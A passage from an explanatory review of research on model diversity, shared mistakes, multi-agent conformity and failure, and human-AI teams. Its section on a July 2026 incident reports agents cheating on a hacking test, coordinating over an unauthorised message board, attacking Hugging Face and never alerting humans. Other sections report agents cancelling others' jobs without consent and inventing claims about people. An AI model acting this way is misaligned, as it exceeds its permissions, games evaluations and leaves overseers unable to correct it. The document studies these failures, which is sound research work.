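SND is the average distance between pairs of members, not a count of members like the Vendi score. Three robots that are all 0.4 apart score 0.4, and so do thirty, so SND can compare teams of different sizes. But the average can hide a specialist. If four of five footballers behave identically and the fifth is 1.0 away from each of them, four of the ten pairs are 1.0 apart and the other six are 0 apart, so SND is again 0.4.

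Something like this happened in the five-a-side games, where one player in a diverse team learned to stay in goal and wait for opponents. The pairwise distances showed that it behaved very differently from the rest. That may help the team win, but it is a poor sign for redundancy. SND compares what players would do in the same position, so a large distance means that the others would do something else in goal. The separate policies that raise SND did help the linked robots recover when a gap narrowed, but Bettini and colleagues did not test whether a higher score means fewer simultaneous failures.

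### Comparing how models write

Tieman and Markou designed a measure specifically to predict shared mistakes. They reason that two models can express the same meaning through different processes, or different meanings through the same process. They expect models that produce answers in the same way will tend to fail on the same inputs. They define the difference between two answers as the length of the shortest program that would turn one into the other. No method can compute that length in general, so they estimate it with file compression.

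A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) be the compressed length of answer x in bytes, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The normalised compression distance is:

NCD = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. The distance between them is (700 − 400) ÷ 500, or 0.6. If one answer largely repeated the other and they compressed to 520 bytes together, the distance would be 0.24.

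This distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they contain, which may have little to do with how a model reaches an answer. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times. Shuffling preserves the length and the characters but destroys their order. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicts the real distance between two models from the distance between their shuffled answers, then took the difference between the real and predicted values:

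score = average over prompts of (NCD − (a + b × shuffled NCD))

Here a and b are the intercept and slope of the line for that prompt. A positive score means that two models' answers differ more in their order and structure than expected from their length and characters. Tieman and Markou call this inferred generative-process diversity.

The correction can separate pairs whose raw distances are almost the same. IBM's Granite and the Hermes model had a raw distance of 0.675, and GPT-5.6 and Grok had one of 0.678. After the correction, the first pair scored −0.047 and the second +0.013. The correction was also needed to predict shared mistakes, because without it, pairs with a greater compression distance shared slightly more mistakes, not fewer.

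### The test on 38 models

The scores came from 38 models' answers to the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used, with 50 answers per request. Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten families of benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and common misconceptions. None of the benchmark questions contributed to the scores.

For each of the 703 pairs of models, the study measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them got wrong. It corrected this rate for the two models' error rates. It also corrected for how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided on those questions, to account for wrong options that models in general tend to choose.

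The main result is a partial rank correlation, which measures how closely the pairs' ranking by diversity matches their ranking by shared mistakes after the effects of accuracy and semantic distance are removed from both. The average across the ten families was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. More diverse pairs shared fewer mistakes in all ten families, though for six of them the result taken alone could have been due to chance. The association was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (−0.452), and close to zero on school mathematics (−0.031), where most models make few mistakes.

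A correlation of −0.216 is modest. Its square is about 0.05, so the measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in the ranking of shared mistakes. A buyer could use the measure to favour one shortlist over another, but not to estimate how often two particular models will fail together.

The comparison with semantic distance depends on which embedding model represents the meanings.

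| Average partial correlation with shared mistakes | MiniLM | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measure, holding accuracy fixed | −0.148 | −0.148 | −0.148 |
| New measure, also holding semantic distance fixed | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| Semantic distance, holding accuracy fixed | −0.019 | −0.093 | −0.106 |
| Semantic distance, also holding the new measure fixed | +0.160 | +0.054 | +0.024 |

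In the bottom row, greater semantic distance does not predict fewer shared mistakes once the new measure is held fixed. Two models whose answers differ in meaning but not in how they are written share as many mistakes as other pairs, or slightly more. But the contrast between the two measures is largest with MiniLM, which processes only the first 256 tokens (word fragments) of each answer. With the stronger embeddings, greater semantic distance predicts somewhat fewer shared mistakes when the new measure is left out, and it predicts them nearly as well as the new measure does.

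Tieman and Markou also tried a version of the measure that removes each model's general tendency to differ from the others, leaving only the difference particular to each pair. The association was stronger (−0.248 to −0.279) and didn't weaken with better embeddings. With this version held fixed, semantic distance kept a small protective association of its own (−0.063 to −0.105), so the finding that semantic distance adds nothing depends partly on which version is used.

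All pairs of models answered the same questions, so question difficulty alone can't explain why some pairs share more mistakes than others of similar accuracy. But the test can't detect a mistake that all 38 models make.

### What the measure gains in a vote

Predicting shared mistakes between pairs of models is useful only if it leads to better groups. Tieman and Markou considered all 501,942 possible groups of five from 38 models and picked the 200 with the highest Vendi scores, calculated from similarities derived from their measure. They compared these with other groups of similar accuracy. Each group answered a question if at least three members gave the same answer, and otherwise left it blank.

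The selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 given by the others. They also gave slightly more right answers (72.4 compared with 71.6). Selecting groups by semantic distance prevented only 0.3 to 0.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, depending on the embedding.

The benefit depends on the voting rule. When at least four of the five had to agree, the selected groups mainly left more questions blank and were no more accurate when they did answer. Under the majority rule, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, but also 1.2 fewer right ones. A hospital that sends blank answers to a doctor might welcome this trade-off, but a service with nobody to take over might not.

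Choosing a good model mattered far more than choosing a diverse group. The best single member of each selected group, chosen using separate questions, was right 84.7% of the time. There was also little diversity to choose from, since a Vendi score of about 2.07 out of a possible 5 was enough to put a group in the top 200.

None of these tests involved agents using tools or exchanging messages. Tieman and Markou note that in such systems a model's output becomes its own or another model's input, so shared tendencies could build up over many steps. The measure compares only the text that users see, not any separate reasoning. It also depends on the compressor, and the association was weaker with the common programs gzip and bzip2, which detect less of a text's structure.

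### When style converges but approaches don't

The link between how models write and how they fail may not extend to people who work with AI. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from data. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, spanning the years before and after AI coding assistants became common.

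Many programs set a random seed, a number that lets others repeat a run exactly. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch's estimates imply that the share of seeded programs using 42 rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release of ChatGPT and 1.2 points a month afterwards. The share had reached 91.9% by May 2026.

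To find out whether this convergence went deeper, Burtch compared programs within each contest using two measures. One counts the words and pairs of words in the code, giving rare ones more weight. The other uses an embedding model trained to find code that does a similar job. To check that these measure different things, Burtch wrote artificial programs combining five methods with five naming styles. Word counts grouped the programs by naming style, and the embedding grouped them by method.

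The real programs became more alike in their wording but not significantly more alike in their approach. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. Burtch attributes this to people telling the assistant which algorithm they want and leaving the routine parts to it.

The evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. The average distance between approaches also fell slightly, and the uncertainty range includes a fall as fast as the one in wording. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were a little more alike. But the effective rank of the approaches, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, showed no decline.

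A compression measure works on the literal text, so it would probably show a loss of diversity among these contestants even if their methods were as varied as before. Tieman and Markou's result covers only models answering by themselves, so the measure would need another test before anyone used it on work that people and AI produce together.

Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data and keeps the rest hidden until the end. Burtch found that scores fell further on the hidden part in contests with more similar submissions. This is consistent with many contestants fitting the visible data in the same way, but Burtch treats it only as an association because the contests also differed in other ways.

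### Choosing a measure and optimising for it

A regulator worried about outages should start with the largest provider's share, because that is the share of customers who would lose service if that provider failed. A publisher worried about repetitive stories will learn more from counting distinct ideas than from an embedding score. A team choosing models to check one another should measure how often they fail together on its own tasks, if it has the correct answers. If it doesn't, Tieman and Markou's measure is the best-supported proxy here, provided the team first rules out models that aren't accurate enough. Someone training a group of robots can use SND to see whether the robots are learning different behaviour, but still has to switch some off to see whether others take over.

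All of these scores become less reliable once someone has a reason to raise them. A company can increase its provider count by buying the same model through two resellers. Text measures are also easy to move. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the answers' embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Some of the change was probably real, since the most common idea became less dominant, but the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled.

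Bettini and colleagues could set SND to any level they chose. Their method splits each agent's policy into a shared part and an individual part, then multiplies the individual parts by the factor that gives the chosen score. This guarantees the score whether or not the differences are useful, and too much difference hurt some of the football teams.

The compression measure could be just as easy to manipulate. A developer might train a model to use unusual sentence structures, so that its answers compress badly alongside its rivals', without changing which questions it gets wrong. Shuffling wouldn't correct for this, because it accounts only for length and characters. Tieman and Markou chose among models that nobody had trained to score well on their measure, so their results don't show what would happen if a contract or regulation rewarded a high score. A buyer can reduce the risk by using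 the proxy only to draw up a shortlist, then testing those models for joint failures on questions the developers haven't seen.

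## Do interacting agents correct one another or fail together?

The measures in the last section all compare answers that models gave separately. Once agents can read one another's work, one agent may catch another's mistake, or the mistake may spread to the whole group. Two models that rarely err together when tested separately could still make the same mistake after a conversation.

Earlier experiments showed that agents can repair a fault that researchers plant in one agent's work. In most of the cases below, researchers planted no fault, and the problems came from how the agents worked together.

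Researchers have classified such failures in several ways. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by origin into three groups, which Srinivasan and colleagues summarise as flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the work. A 2025 report on risk analysis by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, lists six failure modes: errors that cascade from agent to agent, failed communication, monoculture collapse, conformity, agents' poor understanding of what other agents know or intend, and mixed motives. Only monoculture collapse requires the agents to be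 alike, so a varied group could suffer from the other five.

### Convergence

Agents that receive messages only from one another may run out of new ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic or goal. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents could look up their own earlier messages but received no outside information.

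The researchers embedded each ten-round block of text and measured its semantic distance from the first block. The agents kept using new words throughout, but the second half of a conversation was on average only 0.192 away from its beginning, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning and about 1 means unrelated. Separate conversations also stayed fairly close to one another. Reddit discussions of the same topics and length varied more in meaning, by 0.140 on the same scale.

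Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse, but their direct evidence of narrowing is slight. The Vendi score, divided by the number of texts so that its maximum is 1, fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations. The gap between the agents and the Reddit users was much larger, at 0.313, so the agents' range of ideas seems to have been small from the start.

The researchers then tried thirteen ways of restoring variety, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds. They changed the agents' instructions and memory, added more agents, interrupted the conversations with random material every 30 rounds, and put models from different families in the same conversation. None of these reliably widened the range of ideas.

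Some of the changes made the agents look more diverse without giving them more ideas. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. In another test, when the researchers trained a model to produce more diverse output, its conversations became less like one another, but only because each broke down into different nonsense.

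The failure of mixed groups is the most relevant result here, but Kong and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because they ran only three conversations for each model and condition and applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The models also didn't all drift in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna became more collectivist in their writing, while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 became more individualist.

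A single model talking to itself levelled off in much the same way, so interaction may not be the cause. Reducing the models' tendency to agree with their conversation partners didn't help. Kong and colleagues suspect that models increasingly repeat whatever already dominates the conversation, and they found internal components in a small Llama model that do this. If they are right, new information from outside should help more than extra agents. The experiments didn't cover agents that run code or deal with customers, which receive such information all the time.

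### Conformity

A group can also settle on a wrong answer because members who had the right one give in to the others. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer to a simple question, participants in the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment went along with it about 32% of the time.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts the experiment for language models. A model sees seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and must then answer without writing out any reasoning. Other versions let the model reason first, give it an ally, or tell it who the other participants are. The paper's main conclusion is that models conform more to peers of their own kind. This would be a problem for a team of copies, which tend to make the same mistakes and would also be more willing to accept them from one another.

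*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured conformity in 23 open-weight models. When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact without options. As with Chen's co-failure rates, the models look safer on multiple-choice tests than on open questions.

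Agents need to hold their position when they are right and accept correction when they are wrong. The paper calls these abilities resistance and receptivity, and finds that attempts to reduce conformity increase resistance but reduce receptivity, so making agents more stubborn isn't a simple solution.

Making an agent conform less to its peers can also make it less accurate. Suppose an agent working alone answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its peers all give the right answer on 10 of the 20 questions it misses, and all give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 80 it gets right. If the agent switches to the peers' wrong answer 22.8% of the time and to their right answer 60% of the time, it loses about one right answer and gains six, which brings its score to about 85. If new instructions lower those rates to 10% and 30%, it loses half an answer on average and gains three, which brings its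 score to 82.5.

If the peers are copies that share nearly all of the agent's mistakes, they might be right on only one of the 20 questions it misses. Discussion can then hardly help, however receptive the agent is.

Shared mistakes also make a unanimous wrong group much more common, as in the example of the three reviewers. If a company adds one different model to a team of seven copies of another model to catch their mistakes, that model is therefore in the same position as Asch's participants.

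*CONCAT* (2026) points out that most conformity studies show a model either a unanimous group or a carefully controlled opposition. Real teammates are more likely to give a mix of answers with varying confidence. The paper also cites earlier findings that models conform less when they are larger or were confident in their first answer. The figures for the 23 models are therefore better treated as a measure of what strong pressure can do than as a forecast for an ordinary team.

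### Lapsed responsibility

Agents may notice a problem, or be able to find it, and still do nothing because it isn't part of their job. Srinivasan and colleagues studied this in teams of one project manager and eight coders.

In one task, an agent or team had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient.

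Nobody could meet both the safety goal and the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of the 28 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. Keeping to the budget would allow treatment for only 14 patients, so at least half of the sepsis cases would go untreated. The researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score. A program that treated everybody would score 100%, so the score partly reflects which goal an agent or team put first.

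The safety score was about 59 points lower when Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, ran the team than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models.

Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

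Two other measures worked better. In one, the manager made a single coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each change added to the basic team's safety score, and how many points higher than that team the single agent scored.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 |
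|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +54.2 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
| Safety document | +53.5 | +15.8 | +7.3 |
| Safety lead | +78.9 | +23.1 | +37.6 |
| Safety lead and document | +84.2 | +29.0 | +36.1 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +59.5 | +35.7 | +34.8 |

The group chat nearly eliminated the gap for Mythos Preview but did not help Opus 4.6. The lead and document together were the most reliable combination across the study's tasks.

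To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and check whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, whether any saw that it would harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Single agents led teams by 24 points on average across the five models, but by only 4 points in a statistical model that controlled for these behaviours. The safety document didn't make testing more common. It probably worked by making the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

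In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap in this task, which could have been chance. The Mythos Preview team was only 3 points behind the single agent, while the other models' teams were 12 to 17 points behind. A team's good result on one task is therefore little evidence of how safely it will do another.

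The sepsis failure differs from the shared mistakes in earlier sections because the model was able to do what was needed. It usually ran the necessary test when it worked alone, so all nine team members could presumably have run it. Adding more coders, or more varied ones, might not help unless one of them had the job of checking the whole program. But every team ran on a single Claude model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a coder on a different model would have been more likely to step in.

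### Conflict over shared resources

The coders in these teams were working on the same project, but agents that act for different people may have to compete for the same budget, calendar or computer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two ways of handling this in 77 scenarios, either giving each person their own agent or having a single coordinator act for everyone.

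In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes included in a software release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients tried to get appointments at a full clinic, so someone with a routine appointment had to move. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often the clinic saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

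| | One coordinator | Separate agents that can send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

The agents sharing the computing budget did far worse still without messages, at 7%. But in the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another did about 11 points better than those that could, in the runs that allow a direct comparison. All the agents could see the calendar and the patients' notes, and this was apparently enough for them to coordinate.

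The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen instead stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group score alone would have made the interference look like good coordination.

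In the clinic, the researchers sometimes spread the facts about a patient over several phone calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 agents then failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. But the agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

In a fourth set of scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip where one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs, that agent ordered before the message arrived. Over half of the runs with Claude agents also included at least one invented claim about a person.

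Each failure needed a different remedy. For the computing budget, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator once they had a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. For the meals and trips, putting a lead in charge of the order worked no better than running the scenario again, but a software rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages did help. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded under this rule, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

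Teams of separate agents can therefore match or beat one coordinator, but only after somebody has found out what is going wrong. The coordinator also has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with everyone's requests, while each separate agent starts with only one. In many real situations, the users have no coordinator they would all trust. Since Paliskara and colleagues tested one model at a time, their results don't show how agents from different companies would share a budget.

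### The spread of bad behaviour

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents encouraged one another to do something that many of them recognised as wrong. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

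OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and about 1,200 of them used a message board as an unauthorised channel. Most of those that found the board had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few acted on this. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead after a different agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some thought alerting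 a human wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

The agents did correct one another on some matters. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. They also tested one another's theories about why their virtual machines kept restarting, and quickly rejected a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

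But the agents never corrected the mistaken belief behind the whole effort, which was that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the secret codes that the test asked for. They had read about this check in a published paper and spent days trying to get round it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, and the agents had already found a way to work out the codes, so they could have passed by submitting them. Anyone could see when a machine restarted, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't normally tell the others what had happened. The paper was a common cause, like the faulty register in the example of the three reviewers, and discussing it gave a thousand agents no more information than one already had.

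### What the incident shows about similar agents

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their similarity may well have made the failure worse. METR noticed that agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, and suggests this may be because they ran on the same or similar models. But there are at least three other explanations for why the agents failed together, and nobody ran the test with a mixed group for comparison.

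One explanation is that the agents had the same kind of problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents might have tried to cheat on an impossible task even if they had never communicated.

The messages agents exchange can also lead them to fail together. Among 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in soon after it began. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. But the 90% figure doesn't show how persuasive the messages were, because these agents had already chosen to stay on a board devoted largely to cheating. METR's dataset also left out agents that never used the board, and OpenAI found some that read it and refused to take part.

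Training is the third. OpenAI believes that agents learned to look for unauthorised ways of communicating because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks. It also found that training had rewarded some forms of cheating, which may have encouraged more. METR didn't investigate these causes. If they are the main ones, a different model trained in a similar way could have behaved just as badly. The fact that GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack is consistent with this, but they came from the same company and probably shared much of their training.

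A later test by OpenAI suggests that the model only partly explained the agents' behavior, and that agents running on the same model can behave very differently in different settings. With the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into computer systems during the hacking test could fall by a factor of more than 100.

Most of these agents saw what was happening, but none raised an alarm. Whatever the reason, this suggests that a system shouldn't rely on its agents as the only check on one another. OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests, so only the agents were watching. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

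### How to test whether mixed teams do better

None of this evidence settles whether a team of different models would correct more mistakes than a team of copies. Kong and colleagues did mix models, but they measured the variety of ideas, not the number of mistakes.

A good test would separately vary whether a team's agents run on the same model and whether they can see one another's work. The models should be about equally good, and researchers should also test a team of copies of each one, so that a mixed team can't do better just by including a better model. They should count mistakes that the agents make naturally, since a planted mistake may be easy for any agent to spot. They should also hide which model each agent runs on, at least in some runs, in case agents put more trust in others that run on their own model.

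The table gives invented figures for the share of jobs in which a team's finished work contains a serious mistake. The last three rows are alternative results for the mixed teams.

| | Members work separately | Members see one another's work |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 20% | 28% |
| Mixed team, result A | 14% | 22% |
| Mixed team, result B | 14% | 15% |
| Mixed team, result C | 14% | 30% |

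In result A, the mixed team is 6 points better in both columns. Its members make different mistakes, but contact harms the team as much as it harms a team of copies. In result B, the advantage grows to 13 points with contact, so the mixed team is also better at stopping mistakes from spreading. Result C would mean that different models work together badly, perhaps because they misunderstand one another. A buyer who had tested the models only separately would expect the mixed team to do better in all three cases and would be wrong about result C.

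The sepsis task would be a reasonable place to start, because the software Srinivasan and colleagues released lets each agent run on a different model. At its release, the software fully supported only Anthropic's models, so the first mixed teams might not be very diverse.

The test would also need many more runs than the original study, in which researchers detected a gap of 59 points with about 30 runs of each arrangement. Safety scores on this task varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. To have a good chance of detecting that contact harms copies by 10 points more than it harms mixed teams, researchers would need about 230 runs in each of the four conditions, or more than 900 in total.

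## Do people make a mixed system more diverse and resilient?

A team can also gain variety by including people. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, collect evidence that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Tired doctors report more major errors, and doctors tend to overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis they have seen recently. Language models invent facts, and their accuracy can depend on the order in which they receive clinical information. If people and models also err on different cases, each can catch some of the other's mistakes, which is the hope behind most human review of AI. But people who read a model's answer may repeat its mistakes, and people who all consult the same few models may start to make similar mistakes.

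### Doctors and models that answer separately

The best-known evidence for the hope that people make a mixed system more diverse and resilient comes from medical diagnosis. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases with known diagnoses from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

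A program then combined the lists. Each list gave a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight that reflected how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. Suppose three equally weighted sources each put a different wrong diagnosis first and the same right one second. Each wrong diagnosis scores 1 and the right one scores 1.5, so the right one wins although no source put it first. If two of the sources put the same wrong diagnosis first, it scores 2 and wins.

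Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding one physician's list improved every model. The table shows how much physicians could add to the model that missed the fewest diagnoses. A miss means the right diagnosis wasn't among the top five. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| | One physician | Group of five physicians |
|---|---|---|
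| Model missed | 34% | 34% |
| Physician or group missed | 49% | 22% |
| Both missed | 24% | 15% |
| Both would miss if errors were independent | 17% | 7% |

A single physician named the right diagnosis in about 30% of the cases this model missed, and a group of five did so in about 55%. Perfectly combining the lists could therefore cut misses from 34% to 24% with one physician and to 15% with five. But people and models still missed the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent, probably because some cases were hard for everyone.

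Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different mistakes, though they don't calculate how much of the gain this explains. The physicians can't have improved the models' results by being more accurate, since most of the models were more accurate than they were. When two models were both wrong, they ranked the same wrong diagnosis first more often than a physician and a model did when both were wrong.

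The gain was smallest for the best model, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes for a physician to catch. The platform also chose cases partly for their educational value, so Zöller and colleagues treat the gains they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

### When people see the model's answer

These physicians never saw the models' answers, but in most experiments on human-AI work, and in most offices, a person reads the model's answer before deciding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

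People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But where researchers also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would fall at about the 36th percentile of solo scores for the better of the two.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a doctor alone is right on 70 of 100 cases and a model is right on 85. After seeing the model's answers, the doctor corrects 40% of the 30 wrong diagnoses but abandons 5% of the 70 right ones. The doctor is then right on 70 + 12 − 3.5 = 78.5 cases, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) calls these two percentages the correction rate and the misleading rate. It found that physicians occasionally gave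 up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI suggestion.

The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, and these vary widely. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent from another model family audited more of the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that different families may make similar errors. Still, they found the same pattern in their earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which mostly used older kinds of AI.

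*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that earlier work, combinations of a person and an AI did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person (g = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). As models improve, more human reviewers will probably be the weaker partner. The newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments that also differed in other ways.

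Some pairs of a person and an AI outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

One reason for the mixed record may be that people and models give more similar answers once they interact. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. People can also influence models. In another trial, a model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. That comparison used only 58 cases.

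Combining separate judgements avoids this problem. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, GPT-4 and Claude 2 made better forecasts after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. One of its datasets allows a direct comparison, because 21 doctors diagnosed the same 504 bowel lesions on video twice, first without AI advice and then, at least two weeks later, with it.

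### Forecasters after ChatGPT

People could gradually lose their independence from AI models even if no employer asks them to review AI output. In the forecasting study that found highly correlated errors among three models, Spiro also tested whether human forecasts had moved towards those of the models. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared the community's last forecast before November on each question with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

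The community's forecasts did tend to move towards the models' forecasts. But people learn more as an event approaches, and a good model's forecast also tends to be closer to the truth than an old human one. Spiro therefore separated the two influences:

change in forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + b₂ × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

Here b₁ measures movement towards the truth and b₂ measures any further movement towards the models. The estimate for b₂ was 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the community forecast had been 40% and the models' forecast 80%, this would mean a shift of about 0.9 percentage points towards the models. The 95% interval runs from about 1 point away from the models to about 3 points towards them.

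The test therefore rules out wholesale copying but not a small influence. Spiro calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Many of the later forecasts came only about two months after ChatGPT appeared, before the models that Spiro used for comparison existed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site reports a median, which hardly moves if a minority of people copy a chatbot.

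Spiro also compared people's and models' biases by subject. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by about 25 points, and their biases followed a similar pattern across five subjects (a correlation of 0.87). Models may have picked up these biases from human writing. If so, people and models can share mistakes even if the people never use AI. The correlation fell to −0.28 on questions that closed after the launch, but with only five subjects this could easily be chance.

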